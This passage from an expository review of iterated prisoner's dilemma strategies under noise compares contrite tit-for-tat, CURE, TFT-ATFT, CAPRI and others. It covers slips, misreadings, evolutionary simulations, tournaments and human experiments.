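When w is above 2/3, any departure from the rule loses points. Slips eventually produce every pair of standings, so a strategy that departs from the rule in any of them does worse against contrite players than they do against each other. Sugden concluded that the contrite strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare newcomer can spread among its users.

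### The weak defence against AllC

Contrite tit-for-tat fails the distinguishability test. When it defects by accident against AllC, it goes into bad standing and cooperates in the next round. This restores its good standing whether or not the co-player has retaliated, so it never detects that AllC cooperates unconditionally. The effect of the slip lasts one round, and the payoff gap is 5e, the same as for TFT.

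AllC still does slightly worse than contrite players, because after a partner's slip it cooperates and gets 3, where a contrite player would defect and get 5. At e = 0.01, AllC scores 0.02 points a round less than contrite players in any mixture of the two strategies. This disadvantage approaches zero as slips become rare, and in a small population chance can easily outweigh it.

Yi and colleagues leave contrite tit-for-tat out of their comparison because it relies on standing as well as recent moves. They cite Christian Hilbe's 2009 paper *Contrition does not ensure cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. The strategy's weak defence against drift is one good reason to doubt that contrition ensures cooperation.

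### Why no fixed number of past rounds is enough

Murase and Baek represent contrite tit-for-tat as a machine with four internal states, one for each pair of standings. They note that a rule based on past moves would need an infinitely long memory to do the same job. The reason, according to Boerlijst and colleagues, is that a run of alternating defections looks the same whoever started it.

Suppose the two players have taken turns defecting for a long time, and B alone defected in the last round. If B began the run, B's defections are offences and A's are punishments. B is now in bad standing, so A should defect. If A began it, through a series of slips, A's defections are the offences. B has just punished the latest one, so both players are in good standing and A should cooperate. If the run began more than m rounds ago, the last m rounds are identical in the two cases, however large m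 is. A player who has kept track of the standings can still tell the cases apart, because each update starts from the previous standings.

### Cumulative reciprocity

*Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategy called CURE, in which a player tracks the co-player's defections so far minus its own. The player cooperates as long as this difference is no higher than a tolerance Δ, and otherwise defects. With Δ = 2, for example, it defects only when the co-player has defected at least three more times than it has.

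Each extra defection is worth 5 points, so the count kept by a CURE player, A, measures how far it is behind its opponent, B. Once the count is above Δ, A defects, and B cannot raise the count further. B's lead therefore never exceeds 5(Δ+1) points unless A cooperates by mistake.

If A cooperates by accident against AllD, the count rises by one, and A will not cooperate on purpose until B has made up for that defection too. TFT keeps no count, so at e = 0.01 AllD scores 0.05 points a round more than TFT, or about 500 points over 10,000 rounds. AllD's lead over a CURE player with Δ = 1 would average about 65 points in that time, because it grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Li and colleagues prove that a CURE player and its co-player have equal average payoffs in the long run, whatever the co-player does and however often the players slip.

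Two CURE players also recover from slips with little loss. One player's count is always the negative of the other's, so they can never both intend to defect in the same round, even if their tolerances differ. This makes CURE much less sensitive to a mismatch than two different friendly rivals are. With Δ of 1 or more, the players ignore the first slip, and the other player's next slip may cancel it. They retaliate only when one player's slips have pushed the count over the tolerance. The formula for cooperation in Li and colleagues' paper implies an average loss per player of about e + e/(2Δ+1).

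| Tolerance Δ | Payoff with itself at e = 0.01 | Largest lead for B between A's slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.980 | 5 points |
| 1 | 2.987 | 10 points |
| 2 | 2.988 | 15 points |
| 3 | 2.988 | 20 points |

With zero tolerance, CURE repairs a slip exactly as contrite tit-for-tat does. Raising the tolerance, Δ, to 1 brings most of the possible gain. Higher values add almost nothing and let an exploiter gain more unpunished points at the start, and a 20-point lead is substantial in a game of 50 rounds.

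### What CURE achieves, and its weakness to AllC

Li and colleagues introduced CURE, with Δ = 1, at 0.1 per cent of a population that otherwise used a single strategy. It took over in six of nine cases, including against AllD, TFT, generous TFT and contrite tit-for-tat. To displace win-stay, lose-shift at a slip rate of 1 per cent, it had to start at about 49 per cent of the population. The two strategies do poorly against each other because all four outcomes of a round occur equally often, so each averages 2.25. When CURE competed with 14,641 one-round strategies, it came to dominate at the usual payoffs, but win-stay, lose-shift came to dominate when the reward R was 3.675 or more.

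CURE could not invade AllC, which does slightly better because it never retaliates and so avoids occasionally losing payoff by doing so. At e = 0.01, an AllC player earns 2.990 against CURE, while two CURE players with Δ = 1 earn 2.987 against each other. CURE also earns no more than AllC when the two play each other, since it holds its co-player to an equal payoff. It therefore fails the distinguishability test completely, whereas contrite tit-for-tat keeps a small advantage over AllC.

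How well CURE does depends on which other strategies are available. Li and colleagues found that AllC, AllD and CURE can coexist stably. Zhang and colleagues found that CURE beats their own strategy, CORE, when only these two compete. When they added AllC, it spread at CURE's expense, and CORE, which exploits AllC, then took over.

Li and colleagues also had 172 people play in pairs for at least 20 rounds. In half of the pairs, a computer reversed 10 per cent of decisions. Without errors, all eight strategies tested fitted the participants' choices equally well. With errors, only CURE, with Δ = 3, correctly predicted all 20 decisions for a substantial share of participants.

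This is weaker evidence for CURE than it seems. Before every decision, the screen showed how often each player had cooperated so far, the same tally that CURE uses. The eight strategies also didn't include AllC, and someone who always cooperated would usually fit a rule that tolerates three extra defections.

### One misread move

So far both players have seen every move correctly. Now suppose that two players using the same strategy are cooperating, and that in round 1 A records B's cooperation as a defection. Nobody slips or misreads anything after that. These are the moves actually made:

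| Strategy | A's moves, rounds 1 to 6 | B's moves, rounds 1 to 6 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | c d d c c c | c c d c c c | Cooperation |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | c d c d c d | c c d c d c | Retaliation cycle |
| TFT-ATFT | c d c d c d | c c d c d c | Retaliation cycle |
| CAPRI | c d c d d d | c c d c d d | Mutual defection |

Contrite players fall out because each comes to believe that the other is at fault.

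| Round | A's move | B's move | Standings in A's record | Standings in B's record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | c | c (A records d) | B is bad | Both good |
| 2 | d | c | Both good | A is bad |
| 3 | c | d | B is bad | Both good |
| 4 | d | c | Both good | A is bad |

In round 2, A defects to punish B for the imagined defection and treats the matter as settled. B has done nothing wrong, so it counts A's move as an unprovoked defection and punishes A in round 3, which A counts as a new offence. From then on, each player counts its own defections as justified and the other's as offences, so neither ever becomes contrite. Each averages 2.5 points a round.

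The cycle ends only if the player who is due to defect cooperates by accident, which happens with probability e each round. If the other player defects by accident instead, the cycle resumes a round later. The cycle therefore lasts about 1/e rounds, or 100 at e = 0.01.

TFT-ATFT fails when a move is misread because the player who should make amends doesn't know it. Suppose A misreads B's cooperation in round 1 as defection, and so defects in round 2. A would start a repair if its own defection looked unprovoked, but in A's record, (cd, dc), it looks like an ordinary reply to B's, so A carries on with TFT. By round 4 the false entry has dropped out of A's two-round memory and both players remember the same history, but they are now in a retaliation cycle. Any single slip ends the cycle, after about 50 rounds on average at e = 0.01.

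With CAPRI, A punishes once and cooperates again in round 3, as its rules require. B defects in that round to punish A's defection. A's last three moves are now cdc, and in A's record B's are dcd. B looks like an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating, so A defects. B cooperates in round 4, which puts it in the same state A had been in, and then defects too. Both earn 1 point a round until one of them cooperates by accident, which again takes about 50 rounds.

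Win-stay, lose-shift responds to a misreading as it does to a slip. Each player loses 2.5 points on average, and after two rounds both cooperate again. Boerlijst and colleagues designed another strategy with this immunity, Prudent Pavlov. Its users mark some of their own defections but keep no record of the co-player's standing. After a misreading, two users defect together for two rounds, then cooperate again.

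### Why defensible strategies cannot repair a misreading

Win-stay, lose-shift and Prudent Pavlov both give AllD free rounds, and Prudent Pavlov cooperates with it every third round. A short proof shows that no deterministic strategy with a finite memory can be defensible and also let two players who use it return to lasting cooperation after a single misreading without a further mistake.

1. Suppose they do return. Then A's record runs from mutual cooperation back to mutual cooperation, so it forms a loop.
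2. If A had defected less often in this loop than B appeared to, B could defect for real, follow the same moves and profit each time. Defensibility rules this out. Since A's record contains one defection that B never made, A must have defected at least once more than B really did.
3. B's record is also a loop, and it is accurate. By the same argument, B must have defected at least as often as A.
4. Both cannot be true, so the players never return.

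A defensible player has to recover every point it believes it has lost. After a slip, both players agree on who owes how many points, but after a misreading each believes the other owes them. A longer memory doesn't help, because the proof holds for any finite memory length. Players can avoid the problem only by letting some defections go unanswered. Generous TFT does this at random and recovers from a misreading just as it does from a slip.

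### How rare misreadings must be

A defensible strategy thus depends on slips to recover from misreadings. Let f be the chance that a player misreads the co-player's move in a given round. If f is much smaller than e, the average loss per round is the rate of misreadings, 2f, times the loss each one causes.

| Strategy | Points lost per player after one misreading, e = 0.01 | Average loss per round |
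| --- | --- | --- |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.5 | 5f |
| TFT-ATFT | 25 | f/(2e) |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 50 | f/e |
| CAPRI | 100 | 2f/e |

For the last three strategies, the loss depends on the ratio of misreadings to slips. To keep it below 0.05 points a round, misreadings must be about 10 times rarer than slips for TFT-ATFT, 20 times rarer for contrite tit-for-tat and 40 times rarer for CAPRI. The figure for TFT-ATFT quantifies Yi and colleagues' conclusion that the strategy withstands misreadings if the time between them is much longer than 1/e.

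For contrite tit-for-tat, a formula covers any ratio of small rates. Misreadings end cooperation at a rate of 2f. The cycle returns to cooperation at a rate of e + f and, when a player misreads again, turns into mutual defection at a rate of f. Mutual defection goes back to the cycle at a rate of 2(e + f). Leaving out the small cost of repairing slips, the average payoff is

3 − q − q², where q = f/(e + 2f).

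If misreadings are a tenth as common as slips, this gives 2.91. If they are equally common, it gives 2.56, and if slips never happen, it gives 2.25, the same as TFT. Players who make fewer slips but misread just as often therefore do worse.

### Misreadings that CURE never forgets

The proof above does not apply to CURE, because CURE keeps an unbounded count instead of a finite memory. With a tolerance of 1 or more, a single misreading makes A's count one too high, but both players are still within their tolerance and continue to cooperate.

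Misreadings cause trouble later, because nothing corrects the count. Li and colleagues analyse only slips, but the effect of misreadings follows from their rule. If both players see every move correctly, their counts add up to zero. Each time a player records cooperation as defection, the sum goes up by one. Slips never change the sum, because both players record them. It falls only when a player records a defection as cooperation, which is rare between cooperating players because they seldom defect.

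The sum therefore climbs. Once it reaches 2Δ+1, one player or the other is always over the tolerance and they take turns retaliating, and at 2Δ+2 both defect. Misreadings start to push the sum down as well as up only at this stage. In the long run, the players both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, take turns retaliating in half and both defect in a quarter, for an average payoff of 2.25. This holds however rare misreadings are and whatever the tolerance.

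Starting from zero, the sum takes about (2Δ+1)/(2f) rounds to reach the point of trouble, so a higher tolerance delays it. At f = 0.001, it takes 1,500 rounds for Δ = 1 and 3,500 for Δ = 3. In games of a few hundred rounds, CURE is therefore better protected against misreadings than the other defensible strategies here. In much longer games, its users would need to gradually discount old entries, and a patient opponent could then defect, wait for the count to recover and defect again.

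### Protection against exploitation survives

Misreadings do far less harm to defensibility than to cooperation. A TFT player who misreads a fraction f of moves plays the wrong move in the same fraction of rounds. If its opponent B cooperates in a share x of the rounds, B's lead is 5f(1 − 2x) per round. The lead is largest against AllD, at 5f, and this limit approaches zero as f does, whatever the slip rate. The same limit applies to CURE.

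Strategies that fix the co-player's payoff also keep most of their control when moves are misread. For example, if A uses the strategy that holds B's average at 2 but misreads a fraction f of the outcomes, Akin's identity still limits B's average to between 2 − 2f and 2 + 2f. If A misreads one move in a hundred, B averages between 1.98 and 2.02.

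## How the strategies fare in tournaments and evolving populations

Efficiency and defensibility both concern a single pair of players. In a population, a strategy spreads when its users earn more than the other members on average across all their matches, and a player can earn less than the others without losing a match. For example, if one CAPRI player joins a population of TFT players and slips are rare, it ties every match at 2 points a round. The TFT players average 2.25 with one another, so they have no reason to copy it. A TFT-ATFT player in the same position also ties its matches, but at 2.67 points a round, so others will copy it.

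### The neutral chance of takeover

Murase and Baek proved in 2020 that friendly rivals have one guarantee in a population. In their model, N players all play one another. From time to time, one player compares payoffs with another and may adopt the other's strategy, with a probability that rises with the other's payoff advantage. New strategies arrive so rarely that each takes over or dies out before the next appears.

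A newcomer that always earns exactly what everyone else earns takes over with probability 1/N, because each player's strategy is equally likely to be the one that survives. A strategy is evolutionarily robust if no newcomer has a better chance than that. Call the residents' strategy Y and the newcomer's X, and write s<sub>yx</sub> for what a Y player earns against an X player, and so on. The newcomer's chance of taking over is

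ρ = 1 / (e<sup>σL<sub>0</sub></sup> + e<sup>σL<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>σL<sub>N−1</sub></sup>),

where e is here the base of natural logarithms and σ measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. L<sub>i</sub> is the residents' payoff lead over the newcomers, added up over the stages with 1, 2, … and i newcomers, so L<sub>0</sub> is zero.

1. The average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average exponent (Jensen's inequality). So if the L<sub>i</sub> average zero or more, the sum is at least N and ρ is at most 1/N.
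2. That average is proportional to (N−2)(s<sub>yy</sub> − s<sub>xx</sub>) + (N+1)(s<sub>yx</sub> − s<sub>xy</sub>) + (N−2)(s<sub>yy</sub> − s<sub>xy</sub>).
3. If Y is a friendly rival, none of the three differences is negative. No pair does better than full cooperation, no co-player earns more than Y does, and no co-player earns more than R.

The newcomers may still be ahead at some stages. For instance, newcomers using a different friendly rival earn more than the residents once they are in the majority. The proof shows only that the residents do at least as well as the newcomers over the route to takeover as a whole.

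If all three differences are zero, the newcomer's chance is exactly 1/N, or 2 per cent in a population of 50. One easy way to construct such a newcomer is to change one entry in CAPRI's table so that the player cooperates in (ddd, ddd). Cooperating CAPRI players hardly ever reach that state when slips are rare, so the variant earns 3 with them and with its own kind. Against AllD, it repeats c, c, d, d, d, which gives AllD 2.6 points a round and the variant 0.6. With the usual payoffs, AllD still earns less than the 3 that the variant's users earn together. In a game where a cooperator loses 1 point and gives the other player 1.5, AllD would earn 0.6 against their 0.5 and could invade.

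The guarantee also holds only as the slip rate approaches zero. At e = 0.01, CAPRI players average only 2.85 with one another because of the time they spend in mutual defection. The variant ends mutual defection immediately, so a lone variant player among them earns about 2.97 and is more likely to spread than a neutral mutant.

### Small fields of competitors

Yi and colleagues tested TFT-ATFT against the 16 deterministic one-round strategies. They used the replicator equation, which describes an infinitely large population in which a strategy's share grows when its payoff exceeds the average. They set T=1, R=1/2, P=0 and S=−1/2, with a slip rate of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.0001. TFT-ATFT took over practically the whole population from 99.3 per cent of 4,854 starting mixtures. They called this a preliminary test because they lacked the computing power to include all the two-round strategies.

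The result is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because TFT-ATFT was the only strategy in the field that could both sustain cooperation and keep defectors out. Only three of its 16 competitors cooperate fully with themselves, and AllD can invade all three at these settings. Win-stay, lose-shift comes closest to resisting invasion, but its users earn 0.485 with one another while a lone AllD player earns 0.495 from them. The test also assumed an infinite population, which removes the effects of chance, so it could not show whether other strategies would drift in.

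Murase and Baek's 2020 simulations introduced ten million newcomers per run into a finite population. The newcomers used reactive strategies, which cooperate with one probability after the co-player cooperates and another after it defects. Both probabilities were multiples of 0.1, which gives 121 strategies. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the co-player's by b. The defaults were b = 3, population size N = 50 and error rate e = 0.001, and Murase and Baek then varied these one at a time.

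When no friendly rival was available, rivals were most common if b was low, the population small or slips frequent, and partners were most common otherwise. When one newcomer in a hundred was a friendly rival, TFT-ATFT reached substantial shares over a broad range of settings, and CAPRI dominated almost everywhere. CAPRI's share was low at N = 2 and at e = 0.00001, though still above what chance alone would give. At e = 0.00001 the partners together outnumbered CAPRI, but no single partner strategy did. When both friendly rivals were available, CAPRI did better than TFT-ATFT.

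This field also lacked any strategy that ties with CAPRI. CAPRI falls into mutual defection with reactive players that seldom forgive, as it does with TFT, and it exploits those that nearly always forgive, as it exploits AllC. The supply of newcomers helped too, because a friendly rival that lost its majority would soon get another chance to regain it.

### Newcomers from the whole three-round set

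Murase and Baek removed both advantages in 2023 by drawing newcomers from all the deterministic strategies with up to three rounds of memory. Picking uniformly from 2<sup>64</sup> strategies would almost never produce a simple one, so they first drew two numbers from 0 to 3, for how many of its own past moves and how many of the co-player's a strategy uses. They then drew a strategy with exactly those memory lengths. Under this scheme, one in 32 newcomers is AllD, and about one in 130,000 is a friendly rival with two rounds of memory, or about eight in a run of a million newcomers.

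In a well-mixed population, where everyone plays everyone, friendly rivals made up only about 0.1% of the population. This was far more than their share of the possible strategies, but too little to affect how much the population cooperated. Large populations with a high b cooperated because other efficient strategies dominated them, though these often replaced one another. Small populations and those with a low b mostly defected, and at b = 1.5 the longer memory hardly helped. Friendly rivals occasionally took over for a short time, then were replaced by strategies that tied with them.

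Small sets of competing strategies also make strategies other than the friendly rivals look stronger than they are. At b = 6 and N = 8, a population limited to one-round strategies settled on win-stay, lose-shift and cooperated almost all the time, whereas a population drawing on the larger set cooperated about 80 per cent of the time. Murase and Baek confirmed that newcomers from the larger set displaced win-stay, lose-shift more easily. It had looked secure because no strategy in the one-round set threatens it.

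### Many groups of two

Friendly rivals did much better when Murase and Baek divided the population into 1,000 pairs. Each player played only with its partner but sometimes copied a player from another pair. A strategy therefore needed a high payoff against itself to spread from one pair to another, and it had to avoid scoring lower than its partner to take over the new pair.

The model's formulas illustrate this at b = 3. Suppose that one of two paired AllD players considers copying a member of another pair, in which both players use the strategy in the left column.

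| Strategy in the other pair | Payoff with its own kind | Chance that the AllD player copies it | Chance that it then replaces the remaining AllD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | nearly 1 | about 1 in 10<sup>13</sup> |
| TFT | 1 | nearly 1 | 1/2 |
| Friendly rival | 2 | nearly 1 | 1/2 |

AllD players readily copy win-stay, lose-shift, but the copy then earns 2 points a round less than its AllD partner and almost always disappears. A friendly rival ties with AllD, so half of the copies take over. TFT replaces AllD just as often, but two TFT players earn only half as much together as two friendly rivals do, so TFT players later copy friendly rivals.

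When strategies could depend only on the previous round, win-stay, lose-shift coexisted with rivals at an intermediate level of cooperation. When they could depend on up to three previous rounds, cooperation came close to 100 per cent even at b = 1.5. Friendly rivals dominated when players tried a new strategy, rather than copying one from another pair, in more than about one in a thousand strategy updates. Below that rate, other efficient strategies replaced them.

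Frequent newcomers protect resident friendly rivals. Efficient strategies threaten these residents by tying with them and spreading by drift. Many of these strategies are weak against rivals, so a steady supply of rival newcomers eliminates them before they can take over, without harming the friendly rivals. A strategy spreading by drift has roughly a 1/M chance of taking over a population of M groups, so newcomers must arrive at about that rate or faster. In a run with 100 groups, the changeover moved to a rate of about one in a hundred, which fits this explanation.

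All the group results come from groups of two, the size at which falling behind a single opponent does the most harm. Murase and Baek also leave open how such groups form.

### Large populations with frequent mutation

Cooperation can also win without groups. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated large populations in which players often try random strategies, for example 1 in 100 players per generation in a population of 1,000 and 1 in 1,000 in a population of 10,000. A strategy is a list of 4 probabilities for one round of memory or 16 for two. All probabilities stay between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which acts as a slip rate. On average, a third start at the minimum and a third at the maximum. Each player meets about two others per generation and then may copy a randomly chosen member of the population.

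With two rounds of memory, populations reached the highest possible payoff in all 289 games that Nowak tested, averaged over ten runs of each game. These games included prisoner's dilemmas in which the cost of cooperating is a large fraction of the benefit. In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, high cooperation survived up to a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.997, or b = 1.003 in the game above. With 100 players and rare mutation, payoffs stayed low in many of the same dilemmas.

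Nowak found that populations usually lose cooperation when reciprocators gradually become too lenient. Frequent mutation slows this change in a large population by maintaining a mixture of strategies, but in a small population it shortens the periods of cooperation. Murase and Baek's well-mixed simulations allowed only one new strategy at a time, which may be why they found so little cooperation at b = 1.5.

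These results weaken the case for friendly rivals in large populations. Nowak describes the winners as strategies that keep cooperating after mutual cooperation and can correct mistakes, and thousands of two-round strategies fit that description without being defensible. The case for friendly rivals is therefore strongest in small groups. Sun and colleagues studied populations on networks, where people play only their neighbours, and found that longer memory helps cooperation evolve, though less so when games are short or mistakes are frequent.

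### Axelrod's field with mistakes

A program's score in a tournament depends on how well it suits a fixed field of opponents. Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1 per cent chance of each move being reversed. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, several entries from the middle of the ranking moved to the top, and TFT lost first place. The new winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds and TFT in 70 per cent. Borufsen's entry, which had rules for ending feuds, came tenth, ahead of TFT. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair to the entrants, many of whom would have added error correction had they known about the noise.

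The 63 entries also competed in a field with 209 newer programs. Without noise, programs trained by computer search took most of the top places, and Borufsen's was the best of the originals, at 16th of 272. With noise, the best original entry placed higher, finishing fifth at a noise rate of 1 per cent and third at 5 per cent. Elaborate rules that had brought little advantage in 1980 were useful when some moves went wrong.

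CAPRI would be a poor choice for a tournament like Axelrod's, because many entrants designed their programs to resemble TFT or to cooperate with it. TFT-ATFT would suit such a tournament better.

### Modelling the opponent

Friendly rivals follow a rule that works whether or not a defection was deliberate. Some tournament programs instead try to tell deliberate defections from mistakes by learning how the opponent behaves and checking each surprising move against that record.

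The best known of these strategies is the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), which Au and Nau entered in a 2005 competition where 10 per cent of moves went wrong (*Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, 2006). DBS estimates how often the opponent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

1. If the opponent has always made the same move after some outcome, the program records this as a fixed rule.
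2. When a move breaks a fixed rule, the program keeps the rule for the time being and watches the next few rounds.
3. If the opponent goes back to its old behaviour, the program treats the odd move as an accident. If the new behaviour persists, it replaces the rule.

If an opponent that has always cooperated after mutual cooperation defects once, DBS keeps cooperating. This loses a few points if the defection was the start of an attack but avoids a feud if it was a mistake. Au and Nau judged the risk worth taking because they had found cooperation hard to restore once both sides were defecting.

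The best version of DBS came third out of 165 programs, with 408.0 points. The two programs ahead of it, with 433.8 and 414.1, belonged to teams whose other members gave up points to help one program win. Au and Nau calculated that DBS would have come first if the organisers had limited teams to ten programs.

The rules of that competition would have prevented friendly rivals from correcting errors. Each player learned the opponent's actual move, but not whether its own move had gone through as intended. A player that doesn't know it has defected cannot make amends, so a mistaken move had the same effect as the opponent misreading the intended one.

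Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, built on DBS with a program that combines two strategies. The program begins with Longterm TFT, which counts the opponent's defections in reply to cooperation. After at least five cooperative moves, Longterm TFT cooperates regardless of the opponent's last move as long as that count is less than two standard deviations above the number expected from slips alone. Otherwise it plays TFT. At a slip rate of e = 0.01, it tolerates 2 such defections in 100 rounds and 119 in 10,000, where slips alone would produce an average of 1 and 100. The allowance for deliberate defections grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the share of rounds in which they are tolerated falls toward zero as the game gets longer.

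Hutter calculates that the best reply to Longterm TFT is TFT. At a slip rate of e, TFT earns about 3 + e in this match and Longterm TFT earns about 3 − 4e, a gap that shrinks toward zero as slips become rarer. Two Longterm TFT players average about 2.99 at e = 0.01, more than two players using any friendly strategy that remembers a fixed number of rounds. However, a Longterm TFT player must know or estimate the slip rate, and never exploits AllC.

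The other half of the program, which Hutter calls ISO, estimates the opponent's four probabilities of cooperating and calculates the reply that earns most against them. The combined program switches to ISO when the expected gain is statistically significant and larger than 0.1 points a round. Hutter tested it against 239 strategies in games of 400 rounds, with noise of 0, 1, 5 and 10 per cent. It outscored every earlier strategy at each noise level, and DBS was the best of the earlier strategies wherever there was noise.

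The program does badly against a copy of itself, as does DBS. Each copy learns that the other forgives and starts to defect, then learns that the other defects and keeps defecting. Hutter fixed this with two rules for returning to Longterm TFT. The program goes back if ISO has earned significantly less than Longterm TFT did, or if the opponent is averaging significantly more than 3 points per round. The second rule removes the incentive to extort. With both rules, the program did slightly worse in the tournament but still beat DBS.

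Like a friendly rival, the repaired program cooperates with copies of itself and makes cooperation the best reply. It also exploits unconditional cooperators. But Hutter set out to maximise the player's own score and did not consider whether the opponent scored more, so the program is not guaranteed to be defensible. A co-player would also find it much harder to check than a table of 16 moves.

### How people play

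People tend to be more patient than any of the friendly rivals described here. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which their moves sometimes differed from what they intended. Participants cooperated much more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, and in those games cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate against a first defection, and many were forgiving, meaning that they tried to return to cooperation after punishing. Participants used a wide variety of strategies, so they had not fully learned what to expect from one another. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists a successful 2016 replication in its atlas of replications.

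Lenient partners are a problem for CAPRI. In this example, a CAPRI player defects by mistake in round 1 against tit-for-two-tats, the simplest lenient rule.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAPRI | **d** | c | d | d | d | d |
| Tit-for-two-tats | c | c | c | c | d | d |

The CAPRI player expects to be punished in round 2. When it isn't, it starts to exploit its partner as it would AllC, and by round 5 the partner no longer tolerates the defections. Both then defect until the CAPRI player cooperates by accident. The pair spends half its time in mutual defection, and each player averages 2 points per round. After the same slip, a TFT-ATFT player would defect twice more and then accept one unanswered defection, and both players would be cooperating again by round 5. The lenient partner would still lose 6 points over four rounds.

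How lenient people are depends on how many mistakes they expect. Proto and co-authors found that players choose less lenient strategies where error rates are higher. They also found that participants with higher IQ scores were less lenient when matched with lower-scoring participants than when they played among themselves. Their explanation is that people with better working memory make fewer errors in carrying out a strategy. Leniency may then be sustainable when error rates are low, since players have few accidental defections to forgive.

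*Its the thought that counts* reports an experiment in which players could see what the other player intended. More than two thirds of participants used strategies that ignored the actual outcomes and reacted only to intentions. They cooperated about as much as people do in games without noise, and used simpler strategies than people do when intentions are hidden. All the error-correcting strategies exist to get around the difficulty of telling accidental from deliberate defection, and that difficulty mostly disappears when players can see intentions.

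In *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) found that less information reduced cooperation. They added random variation to the payoffs, which can lead players to infer the wrong move, as a misreading does.
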